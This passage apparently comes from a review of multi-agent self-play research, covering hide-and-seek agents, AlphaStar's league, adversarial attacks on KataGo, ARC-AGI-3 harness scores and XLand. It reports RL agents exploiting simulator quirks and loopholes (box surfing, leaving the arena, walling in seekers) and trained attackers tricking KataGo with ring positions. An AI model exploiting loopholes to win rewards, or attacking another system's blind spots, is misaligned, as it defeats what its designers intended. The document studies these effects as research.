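where *s* is the reward for movement and *R* is the result of the match, which counts only on the last step. The weight *α* fell steadily to zero, usually within the first 10% to 15% of training. For a humanoid wrestler, *s* was a bonus for staying upright, minus charges for effort, hard knocks and distance from the centre of the ring. After the fade-out, only winning mattered.

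Some wrestlers developed a stable fighting stance and knocked opponents down with their heads. In one run, an agent learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. Blockers raised an arm to stop runners, and the runners learned to duck. Kickers moved quickly left and right near the ball to fool the goalkeeper. Bansal and colleagues gave no specific reward for ducking or feinting. As with the young baboon's scream, though, a feint doesn't show that the kicker had any idea what the goalkeeper expected.

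To test whether competition, rather than the movement reward, had taught these skills, Bansal and colleagues trained other agents that kept the movement reward throughout. These agents lost clearly to the ones whose movement reward had faded out. The losing wrestlers had only learned to stand and move towards the middle of the ring, and the losing kickers carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. This shows that a permanent hand-made reward can distract an agent from winning, but it doesn't measure what competition added, because both groups had opponents.

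Training only against the opponent's latest version, the closest match in skill, gave the worst results. One agent tended to pull ahead early, and the other never recovered. Bansal and colleagues also trained wrestlers against opponents from different stretches of the training history, then had the resulting wrestlers fight one another. Humanoids that had met only the latest version won 25% of these matches on average, while those that had met versions from the more recent half of training won 63%. Ants did best with opponents from the whole of training. Bansal and colleagues suggest this is because an ant moving at random still offers some resistance in a small ring, whereas a random humanoid just falls over.

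After very long training, agents fitted one opponent too closely, and their win rates swung up and down as the two agents in each pair adjusted to each other. Bansal and colleagues reduced the problem by training three policies together and drawing each match's opponent from past and present versions of all three. When the best humanoid from this pool played the best one trained only against itself, the pooled humanoid did significantly better. Pooling made little difference to the ants, perhaps because their behaviour varied little from run to run.

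The shoot-out needed a hand-made curriculum as well. When the ball always started in the same place, kickers learned to score only from there. When the researchers varied the positions of the ball and the players widely from the beginning, the kickers didn't learn to kick at all. The researchers had to start with small variations and widen them gradually, which is the kind of work an autocurriculum is supposed to make unnecessary.

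Bansal and colleagues also ran a small test of transfer. They removed a humanoid wrestler's opponent and exposed the wrestler to gusts of simulated wind, which it had never encountered. They ran the same test on a humanoid that had trained alone to walk. Each trial lasted up to 500 steps, and the first 50 were calm. In the weakest wind, the wrestler lasted 372 steps on average and the walker 179. In the strongest, the wrestler lasted 123 and the walker 95. OpenAI's public summary exaggerated the difference by saying that agents trained to walk "would fall over immediately".

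The wrestler had better balance, but wrestling and standing in the wind both consist largely of staying upright while being pushed. A fairer comparison would be with a humanoid trained alone to stand while the simulator shoved it at random. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the wrestler's balance came from training against a learning opponent or just from being pushed a lot.

### Six rounds of hide-and-seek

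Two years later, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) gave agents objects to use. One to three hiders and one to three seekers played in a square arena with three to nine boxes, two ramps, and walls and rooms whose layout changed from game to game. An agent could move, grab a nearby object or lock it in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Agents could see objects and one another only within a 135-degree cone in front of them, and only if nothing blocked the view.

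A game lasted 240 steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored. After that, every hider received +1 while the whole team was out of sight and −1 while a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. An agent lost 10 points for straying too far outside the arena. The agents received no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

At first, the seekers learned to chase and the hiders learned to run away. Running offers poor protection from a good chaser, and after about 25 million games the hiders learned to build a fort by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them in place. Ramps, which had been of little use before, now gave the seekers a way in. After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the fort and jump over the wall.

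The hiders learned to counter the ramps after only 10 million more games. During the preparation phase, they moved the ramps to the edge of the arena, locked them there and built their fort at a safe distance. This left less time for building, so it was worthwhile only against seekers that used ramps. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies to emerge.

After 380 million games in total, however, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, jump onto the box and ride it to the fort. OpenAI called this "box surfing". It works because the simulation lets an agent push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground, and if the agent is gripping the box beneath it, the box moves too. Seekers had no reason to try this while they could still drag a ramp to the fort. The hiders eventually responded by locking all the boxes before the seekers could move, which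 Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* reports happened after 458 million games.

The sequence fits Leibo and colleagues' idea of exploration by exploitation, because each team found new behaviour just by pursuing its reward. The hiders also learned to divide some of the work, and often carried separate boxes to the building site. But the gains from teamwork were modest. When defending against box surfing, teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

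After the sixth stage, the game stopped producing new problems. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that it allows a limited range of strategies and will probably not produce a seventh stage. The last two stages also depended on a quirk of the simulator that let players ride a box by pulling on it, which is impossible with a real box. The hiders' score kept falling even after they discovered the final defence, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock everything.

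Nobody told the agents to build forts, but the researchers' choices strongly affected how far they got. The preparation phase gave the hiders time to build. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls from the arena, only four of the six stages appeared. When they also reduced each team to one agent, only two appeared, and the hider used boxes as moving shields instead of building a fort. During training, a second network with a complete view of the arena estimated how much reward each agent could expect. When the researchers restricted this network to what the agent itself could see, progress stopped at the third stage with the same amount of computation.

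In a separate measurement, the standard set-up took 132.3 million games and 34 hours of training to reach the fourth stage, somewhat more than the earlier counts imply. Runs that learned from much smaller batches of experience never reached that stage.

The agents were also good at finding mistakes in the simulation. Some hiders left the play area, shielding themselves with boxes. In another version of the game, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers, and Baker and colleagues expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in. This solution worked and was within the rules, but it shows how little control a win-or-lose reward gives designers over the methods agents learn. Baker and colleagues did not test whether the agents would also exploit loopholes in other tasks.

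### Whether hide-and-seek helped with other tasks

Baker and colleagues gave their agents five new tasks to do alone, with the same senses, actions and kinds of object as in the game. The agents could retrain on each task. The researchers compared them with agents that started from scratch and with agents that had already trained with a reward for curiosity. The curious agents had no opponents. They received a reward of 0.1/√*N* for reaching a situation they had met *N* times, so less familiar situations gave larger rewards.

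| Task | What the agent had to do | Effect of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls on the left and right, then predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than curiosity |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which four boxes can be locked, using ramps to move between three rooms | Slightly better than both alternatives |
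| Construction from blueprint | Place a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as starting from scratch, but slightly slower learning |

Baker and colleagues presented the main results as learning curves and gave no overall figure for the gains. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that neither performance nor learning speed had improved drastically. Even the three successes are small gains for hundreds of millions of games of earlier training, since the agents that started from scratch had none.

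The failure on shelter construction is more revealing than the score of three out of five, because the hiders had practised building shelters more than anything else. Baker and colleagues also tested copies of the agents from each of the six stages. On lock and return, performance rose with every stage, and agents from the last stage did 20% better than agents from the first. On the two building tasks, agents that had learned only to chase and run did about as well as agents that had gone on to build forts and move ramps, so the small gain on the blueprint task probably didn't come from learning to use tools. In object counting, first-stage agents did much better than all the others, and they lost the ability with further competition.

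Baker and colleagues suspect that retraining could reuse what the agents had learned to notice, but not what they had learned to do, because their skills were too entangled to adapt easily. The test may have been somewhat harsh, since the researchers randomized the final layer of each network before retraining, which could have discarded part of a skill. The agents coped with small changes to the game itself without any retraining. The hiders' score declined only gradually with four to six hiders instead of the usual one to three, or with one or two extra ramps.

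Competition looked better than curiosity at getting agents to do something recognisable. When Baker and colleagues rewarded curious agents for putting boxes in unfamiliar positions, the agents moved boxes a great deal. When the reward covered everything the agents could observe, they moved boxes much less, because they had so many other ways to find something unfamiliar. Someone therefore had to decide in advance what the agents should be curious about. In hide-and-seek, nobody had to make that decision, because the seekers gave the hiders a reason to build forts.

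Outside researchers disagreed about how much this mattered. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI company Nnaisense, told Quanta Magazine that the result was unsurprising after similar successes in video games, and that he doubted it would be useful. Marc Toussaint of the University of Stuttgart asked whether such work aimed to fit agents to one niche or to give them an animal's ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Judging by the five tests, hide-and-seek mainly fitted them to one niche. Baker himself said the agents were very far from anything he would consider intelligent.

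### Football with physical robots

The hide-and-seek agents started as random networks and ran only in simulation. Newer experiments with language models and robots often start self-play with a model that has already learned a lot. In robotics, researchers can also transfer the trained policy to a physical machine, where tricks such as box surfing stop working.

DeepMind trained miniature humanoid robots to play football in research published in 2024. The robots first learned individual skills in simulation, then combined them through self-play in one-against-one matches. Science News' *Reinforcement learning AI might bring humanoid robots to the real world* reports that the physical robots walked nearly twice as fast as they did with the manufacturer's hand-written controller, turned three times as quickly and got up in less than half the time. They also learned to block an opponent's shots.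 The speed figures show the value of reinforcement learning over hand-written rules, but they don't separate the effect of playing opponents from that of the earlier practice.

On 23 September 2026, the robotics company Skild AI announced that its general-purpose robot model, S1, had played simulated football against recent versions of itself, with scoring as its only objective (*Physical Self-Play*, 2026). S1 had previously trained on human videos, simulations and recordings of people controlling robots. According to the company, it learned during self-play to get up after a fall, dribble past a defender, shield the ball and tackle. After 140 years of simulated play, Skild AI transferred the policy to a physical humanoid and filmed it playing against a person.

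A simulator can accumulate 140 years of play quickly by running many matches at once. Five thousand simultaneous matches at normal speed would take about ten days. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) points out that Skild AI hasn't disclosed how many matches ran in parallel, how long training took or how much computing power it used.

The claim that S1 had a single objective is true only of the self-play stage. Humanoids Daily reports that S1 first practised dribbling and kicking in drills, each with its own reward and a human example to follow. These drills served much the same purpose as the movement reward that Bansal and colleagues used nine years earlier. The robot learned to combine and adapt its skills through competition, but it had already learned some of them in the drills.

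Skild AI says the policy can play against humans and other robots in the real world. Takahashi (2026), in *Skild AI teaches S1 robot to play soccer*, repeats the company's claim that passing and coordination are starting to appear in games with four agents. These claims still lack independent checks. The company's announcement includes videos but no match scores or success rates, and neither press report describes an outside test. The company has promised to share details of its training and transfer methods later.

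Another recent football project provides more informative evidence because it reports how often its robot failed to score, which can't be learned from a selection of videos. KultureGeek's *Un humanoïde apprend à tirer et dribbler avec une caméra de profondeur* describes DAVIS, a system that learned to shoot and dribble without self-play. On a physical robot, it scored with 26 of 38 shots in the easiest condition and 33 of 60 in the hardest. DAVIS hasn't been peer reviewed either, and its robot faced no opponents, so we can't tell from these results which robot plays better.

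Skild AI hopes to revive interest in self-play, which it thinks lost momentum when researchers found it simpler to reward models for answers that a program could check. The company believes self-play will take robots far beyond human ability, and says it is already extending the method to everyday tasks. It has not published a comparison of S1 trained with drills alone and with both drills and self-play, so it is unclear how much playing against opponents contributed, even in football. The company also has not shown that playing football helps a robot learn household or factory tasks.

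## StarCraft, Dota and Go: strong players with narrow skills

The hide-and-seek agents stopped finding new strategies after the sixth stage, perhaps because the game allowed few others. Board games and commercial strategy games allow far more. Between 2016 and 2019, programs that learned wholly or partly by self-play beat leading human players at Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2. If agents can keep learning from competition indefinitely, or gain skills from it that are useful elsewhere, these programs should show some sign of it.

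### Equilibrium and cycling

Two beginners at noughts and crosses can improve by playing each other. One leaves a row of two unblocked and loses, so it learns to block. The other discovers the fork, a move that threatens two rows at once, and its opponent has to learn to prevent forks. Once both have learned all this, every game ends in a draw. If a win counts +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, each player averages zero, and neither can do better by changing only its own play. Their strategies are in equilibrium, so playing each other no longer pushes them to improve.

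An agent can reach equilibrium without learning everything useful about a game. In tic-tac-toe, opening in a corner and opening at the middle of an edge both lead to a draw against perfect play. But the second player can avoid a losing position after a corner opening only by taking the centre, while an edge opening leaves several safe replies. The corner therefore wins more games against beginners. An agent that only plays a perfect copy of itself has no reason to prefer the corner.

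Go also has an equilibrium, but the game has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, so agents are unlikely to reach it. A more practical worry is that agents will keep changing without improving.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how this happens. Suppose version 1 of an agent plays rock 60% of the time, and paper and scissors 20% each. Against it, paper earns 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points per game, rock earns zero and scissors loses 0.4. In naive self-play, an agent trains only against its latest version, so it shifts towards paper. If version 2 plays paper 60% of the time and the other two 20% each, it beats version 1 by 0.16 points per game. In the same proportions, version 3 favours scissors and version 4 favours rock, and each beats the version before it by 0.16. Version 4 is identical to version 1, but a researcher who compared each version only with the one before it would record steady progress.

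### Choosing better opponents

*Fictitious self-play* trains each new policy against an even mixture of all the earlier ones. Suppose the first policy always plays rock and the second always plays paper. The third then faces an opponent that plays each half the time. Paper scores an average of 0.5 per game against this mixture, scissors scores zero and rock loses 0.5, so the third policy also plays paper. Naive self-play would already have switched to scissors. Later policies still cycle through the three moves, but each move stays best for longer because each new policy changes the mixture less. The mixture of all past policies gradually approaches a third of each move, which is the equilibrium, though the newest policy on its own may still be easy to beat.

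*Policy-space response oracles*, a method that Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, choose the mixture more carefully. The steps are:

1. Every policy in a small population plays every other, and the results go into a table.
2. The program treats the table as a game in which a player's only decision is which policy to use, and calculates an equilibrium mixture for that game.
3. It trains a new policy to do as well as possible against the mixture, adds it to the population and starts again.

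If the population contains only rock, the best reply is paper. Given a choice between rock and paper, a player should always pick paper, so the mixture is all paper and the best reply is scissors. With all three in the population, the mixture is a third of each and no reply earns more than zero, so the process stops after two rounds of training. In a large game, each new policy may need a long training run, and the population may need many policies.

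DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that even fictitious self-play was not enough to produce strong agents at StarCraft II, a science-fiction war game. Each player gathers resources, builds a base and commands an army in real time, with only partial information about the enemy. Each kind of unit is strong against some kinds and weak against others, as in rock, paper, scissors. DeepMind trained its program, also called AlphaStar, in a league of agents with three roles.

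*Main agents* try to beat everyone. They play each other and past members of the league, most often the ones they find hardest to beat. *Main exploiters* play only the current main agents, to find their weaknesses. An exploiter that wins with one crude trick is useful even if every other agent in the league could beat it. *League exploiters* play all past members and look for weaknesses that the whole league shares. DeepMind periodically reset both kinds of exploiter to an earlier state, which encouraged them to find different tricks. DeepMind compared the exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing the player's flaws.

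Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, compared these methods in smaller experiments with one map and one match-up. They rated the agents on the Elo scale used in chess. Naive self-play reached 1,519, while fictitious self-play, in which the agent practised against its whole history, reached 1,143. But the naive agent forgot more. It won 46% of games on average against the past version it found hardest to beat, compared with about 70% for the fictitious self-play agent. An agent that split its games evenly between self-play and past versions it struggled to beat reached 1,540 and still won about 70% against its hardest past version. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating to 1,693, and also adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. On the Elo scale, the 284-point gain from both kinds of exploiter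 is enough to win about 84% of games against an agent trained without them.

These results support the idea that opponents can supply useful problems, but DeepMind's engineers had to decide which agents played each other and what each was trained to do, because agents trained only to win did not expose one another's weaknesses well enough.

### What AlphaStar and OpenAI Five achieved

Finding new strategies was also difficult in StarCraft. An agent has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and makes thousands of decisions before it learns whether it has won. If an agent that fights well with ground units starts building aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more games, so it will stop building them before it learns how to use them. Leibo and colleagues' "exploration by exploitation" requires a rival to make the old strategy ineffective, and in StarCraft this didn't happen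 reliably enough.

DeepMind therefore relied heavily on recordings of human games. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players. During league training, DeepMind sometimes gave it extra reward for following a strategy from a human game, and penalized it for straying too far from humanlike play. In the smaller experiments, an agent without any human data reached a rating of only 149, below the 418 of the built-in "Very Easy" opponent. Agents with far more computing power might have found good strategies without human data, but self-play didn't get something out of nothing here, as Sutskever had hoped it would.

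The full league trained 12 agents at once. Each of the game's three playable races had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. Every agent trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's specialised TPU chips, and all 12 together used the equivalent of one chip running for about 46 years. By the end, the league contained almost 900 players, including saved copies. Playing anonymously on the official game server, the final agents earned ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 with the three races. These ratings placed AlphaStar above 99.8% of ranked human players, up from 84% with imitation alone.

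AlphaStar's training record is good evidence against an early plateau. The main agents improved steadily for all 44 days, while the main exploiters became less successful at beating them. Vinyals and colleagues also calculated an equilibrium mixture of all the players that existed at each point in training. The mixture gave little weight to old players, so the league was probably not cycling through the same strategies. One player stayed in the mixture for five days after its creation, until newer agents beat it completely. The record covers only 44 days, so it can't show that progress would have continued indefinitely.

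The human matches are weaker evidence of how easy AlphaStar was to exploit. Opponents played against an anonymous account, so they had little chance to study it and try again. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the matches don't directly measure AlphaStar's vulnerability to repeated play. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional player, said he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

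OpenAI spent ten months training a program called OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, in which two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base. In 2019 it became the first AI to beat the game's world champions, as *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?* (2023) recounts. The match allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, so the program's skill was narrow even within Dota.

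### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. It learns by playing against itself, using much the same method as AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. One part of its neural network suggests moves, and another estimates its chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo uses both to search possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in *visits*, and consider KataGo superhuman from 64 visits per move.

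In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another network purely to beat KataGo. They kept KataGo fixed, so it couldn't adapt, and trained the attacker only on the attacker's own moves. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the network's internal settings. An untrained attacker would have lost almost every game, so the researchers arranged its opponents by hand, starting with early, weak versions of KataGo and gradually moving to stronger ones that searched more.

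The first attacker exploited a loophole in how Go games end. Play stops when both players pass, so the attacker got KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go, then passed as well. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. After Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a simple rule against passing too early, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

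They then trained a new attacker against the repaired program. It learned to lead KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surround the ring and capture it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and this estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. At 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 97.3% of games. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo made ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer. Training this attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

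The attacker beats KataGo, which beats human amateurs, but the attacker is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. This is another rock-paper-scissors cycle, at a level of skill where some researchers had expected such cycles to become rare.

People far weaker than KataGo can also use the attack. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help on a public server. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat almost anyone. Other players have since beaten several leading Go programs in the same way. The attack doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves, so people can copy it. A player only has to build the right kind of position, and KataGo will usually fail to detect the danger until it is too late.

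Self-play may have hidden this weakness because KataGo's opponents shared it. When both players misjudge ring-shaped groups, neither tries to capture one, and neither loses games by building one. The games then provide no training signal to correct the error, even though the players are still far from equilibrium. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) consider self-play a likely cause, though they can't rule out a more general weakness of neural networks.

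### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer began training it on a small share of practice games that started with the ring attack already under way. This worked against the original attacker, which lost all 50 games against one updated version at 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues gave the attacker more training, it won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues retested this defence after KataGo had practised for longer, and also tested two defences of their own. In one, they trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network, which processes small patches of the board at a time, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

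| Defence | Win rate of a newly trained ring attacker at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Practice from positions chosen by people | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The arms race is the most informative test of the autocurriculum hypothesis. In every round, KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. By the end, KataGo could beat attackers from all the earlier rounds. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker from outside the arms race, using less than 5% of the computing power used to train its opponent. It won 81% of games against KataGo at 512 visits.

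All the attackers in the arms race used rings, varying details such as the size of the group or the arrangement of stones inside it. Humans find these differences minor and can stop each version about equally easily. KataGo learned to handle the versions it had met, but not the general rule that beginners can pick up. The arms race kept producing new problems, but they were too similar for KataGo to learn that rule from them.

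The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and Wang and colleagues think much more practice against attackers could raise the computing power needed to exploit KataGo to an impractical level. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them, so more efficient ways to find attacks might help. A varied population of opponents might also reveal weaknesses that copies of one agent share. Both research groups suggest trying population methods such as policy-space response oracles, and Wang and colleagues also mention AlphaStar's league.

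A high win rate against ordinary opponents is poor evidence that an agent will cope with an opponent that looks for its weaknesses. Go should have been a favourable case for self-play, because its rules are simple and an attacker can only place stones or pass. An agent in a less restricted setting would face many more kinds of attack.

### Specialists at one game

None of these programs could do anything outside its own game. AlphaStar even had a separate network for each of StarCraft's three races. Moufarek and Bolton (2026) point out in *From Atari to EVE Online* that AlphaZero used the same learning algorithm for chess, shogi and Go, but DeepMind trained it afresh for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) adds that people had to design AlphaZero's input and output layers separately for each one. General game-playing programs, a separate line of research, can build these layers automatically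 from a description of the rules. AlphaZero was therefore general mainly in its training method.

Moufarek and Bolton also say that DeepMind's work on games helped it build AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. This was a valuable result, but it came from researchers applying ideas from one project to another, not from a Go-playing network applying what it had learned to proteins. The argument for multi-agent training needs the second kind of transfer.

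A program that accepts only Go positions would fail any test outside Go, whatever its network had learned, so retraining the network on a new task would be a fairer test. But the hide-and-seek agents showed only small gains on such tests, and AlphaStar's and KataGo's results give no reason to expect larger ones.

### Playing unfamiliar games

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argued in a 2026 paper that game-playing AI still can't handle games it hasn't seen before. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises their case. Agents trained by reinforcement learning tend to fit their training game too closely, so changing the colours or moving objects on the screen can ruin their play. Programs that plan ahead are more flexible, but they need a fast and accurate simulation of the game, which most modern video games can't supply.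 Language models do surprisingly badly at unfamiliar games, and their success at a well-known one often depends on software that engineers wrote for that game.

Togelius and colleagues propose testing whether an AI can learn to play any of the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store in about the time a person would need, without earlier training on them. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reports their view that when a language model tries a new game, the result is "almost certain failure". According to the article, one agent trained with a curiosity reward may need four million keyboard actions to finish a game, or about 37 hours of continuous play, while people usually work out a new game in under ten hours.

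Earlier tests of language models fit this view. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 540 levels from 118 simple games, and the model failed most of the levels. In *AI GameStore* (2026), seven newer models scored less than 10% of the human average on most of 100 new games. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Gregory Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of general intelligence, said one reason for such failures was that models would mistake a new game for a familiar one, such as Battleships or Pac-Man, and then hold on to the mistake.

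The foundation's own test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to experiment with the controls, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. In September 2026, the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest general-purpose model, on a private set of games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two very different scores because the foundation used two *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to the games.

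In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and it scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations so that it could keep using earlier work. With that harness, Astra's best score was 99.9%, and it scored 96.7% with the reasoning setting off.

The choice of harness affects any comparison with earlier models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, although Sol had used the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the Standard harness underrates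 its models. Preserving Sol's reasoning and compressing its conversations let it solve all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it treats them all alike. The Provider Adapter seems reasonable for comparing a model with people, since a person doesn't lose track of their thinking after every move. With the Provider Adapter and its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and on average it used about half as many. The number of actions measures how much Astra had to try out in each game but leaves out the computing it did between moves, so it doesn't show that Astra thinks more efficiently than a person.

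Astra's results overturn the claim that a language model will almost certainly fail at a new game, at least for games of this kind. The objection about special software is also weaker, because the Provider Adapter manages a model's memory the same way in every game and contains no instructions for any particular game. In a separate test that let Astra run code, it wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with moving guards, for example, it wrote one program to find routes and another to predict the patrols.

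The broader challenge from Togelius and colleagues remains open. ARC-AGI-3's games are small and predictable, and players can take as long as they like over each move. A commercial video game may require fast reactions, many hours of play and some understanding of what its characters want. ARC Prize says its games don't represent the complexity of the real world, and that Astra's score doesn't prove it has general intelligence.

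The result also provides little evidence about whether competition teaches general skills. Astra is a general-purpose model, and the test measured its abilities after training without separating the effects of different kinds of training.

DeepMind earlier tried to make agents more general through multi-agent training, by giving them many different games to play with and against one another. Its current game-playing agent, SIMA 2, instead uses the company's general-purpose Gemini model to follow conversational instructions and play a range of 3D games with an ordinary keyboard and mouse.

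## XLand and Melting Pot: training on many games and testing with strangers

AlphaStar and KataGo each mastered one game, so neither needed skills that would work in another. In 2021, a DeepMind team tried to train a more general agent by generating hundreds of thousands of different games for it. That year, another DeepMind group built a test of whether agents that get along with their training partners can also get along with strangers. Arguments for multi-agent training often conflate the variety of an agent's tasks with the presence of other agents, and these projects help to separate the two.

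### How XLand generates a game

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated 3D space of platforms, ramps and movable objects. A program builds each task from a world, a goal for every player and a set of co-players.

The world is the starting layout. A nine-by-nine grid of tiles allows more than 10¹⁶ different landscapes, and the program scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours over the landscape. Each player carries one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for five seconds. The other removes an object or a player for three seconds, then returns it to its starting position.

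A goal is made of one or more simple statements that one thing is near, on, holding or seeing another. In hide-and-seek, for example, the seeker's goal is "I see the opponent" and the hider's is "the opponent does not see me". More complicated goals join several statements with "and" or "or". A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes at normal speed, and a player scores a point for every step on which its goal is true. Players know their own goals but not one another's.

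The games range from pure cooperation to pure competition. Stooke and colleagues define the cooperativeness of a game as

(situations in which every player scores) / (situations in which at least one player scores).

Suppose one player has to hold a yellow sphere and the other has to stand near a yellow pyramid. Each goal can be met or unmet, which gives four combinations. Both players score in one of the three combinations where at least one scores, so the cooperativeness is 1/3. It is 1 when the players share a goal, and 0 in hide-and-seek.

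The same world and goal can require different behaviour with different co-players. If two players each need a sphere and there are two spheres, an agent should usually take the one its rival isn't heading for. If the rival attacks on sight, the agent may do better to hide, or to use its own gadget first.

### Choosing tasks the agent could learn from

Most randomly generated tasks are either too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything. So before training an agent on a task, the program had the agent and a player that acted at random each play it ten times. It kept the task only if the random player did badly and the agent usually beat it but rarely scored highly. The thresholds for these conditions might, for instance, require the agent to beat the random player by two points in all ten games without ever scoring more than 450. Several agents trained side by side with different thresholds,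 and from time to time a copy of a better agent, with slightly altered thresholds, replaced a weaker one.

Training ran through five generations. At first, the only co-players were an agent that never moved and one that moved at random. The best agent from each generation then joined the pool of co-players, much as past players stayed in AlphaStar's league. The next generation began its training by partly imitating that agent.

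Agents in the first two generations earned reward by making their goal true, then by making it false again, and so on. Stooke and colleagues compare this to self-play in which one agent takes both sides in turn. This reward encouraged the agents to move things around, whereas under the ordinary reward an agent that is already scoring risks losing points if it touches anything.

From the third generation onwards, the filter selected stronger co-players and more competitive games, although nobody had programmed it to prefer them. This resembles an autocurriculum, except that a program chose the problems from a huge range, and rivals were only one of the things it chose.

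According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), training covered about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. Each agent in the last generation took 200 billion steps, which would be roughly 850 years of play at normal speed.

### Results on unfamiliar games

Stooke and colleagues tested the final agent on generated tasks kept out of training and on 42 tasks they designed by hand. The agent scored at least one point in 95% of the generated tasks, which is a low bar because one point means satisfying the goal for one step out of 900. The researchers judged the rest impossible even for a person. Some of these required the agent to make an opponent pick something up. On the hand-designed tasks, the agent averaged 585 points. The maximum score on any task is at most 900, so the agent earned at least 65% of the available points.

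The hand-made tasks included hide-and-seek and capture the flag. As a hider, the agent ran from its opponent, often up a ramp to the far side of a platform, so the seeker had to go round. As a seeker, it stayed right behind the hider. In capture the flag, it usually carried the opponent's cube back to its own base, while the best agent of the previous generation often struggled to find the way.

These new games were made of familiar parts. Training excluded hide-and-seek, for example, but included games in which an agent had to keep another player in sight while that player did something else. Even so, the agent's progress at hide-and-seek is good evidence of transfer between games. Stooke and colleagues saved 13 versions of the final-generation agent during training and had each play hide-and-seek against all the others. Later versions were generally better at both hiding and seeking and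 could still beat earlier ones, although they had never trained against those versions or at hide-and-seek. The improvement presumably came from skills they had learned in other games.

The agent also learned new tasks much faster than an untrained one. On a selection of the hand-made tasks, it scored 39% of the maximum without retraining and 77% after half an hour of practice on each task. Untrained agents given the same half hour reached 9%, and scored nothing on most tasks. This is a far larger advantage than OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents showed on their new tasks. But the untrained agents hadn't had the earlier 200 billion steps of training, so the comparison doesn't show that XLand is better than equally long training of another kind.

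Some failures came from assumptions that had always held in training. No training world contained a pit without a way out, so when the researchers put one in a test, the agent fell in and stayed there. In another test, the agent had to get a co-player onto a particular floor. The co-player was following the agent, so the agent only needed to walk there. It never discovered this in the test, but it learned to do it with half an hour of practice.

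All of these tests took place inside XLand, with the same body, objects and language for describing goals. They show that training on many games can produce an agent that plays many more games of the same family, but not whether the agent could do useful work outside games.
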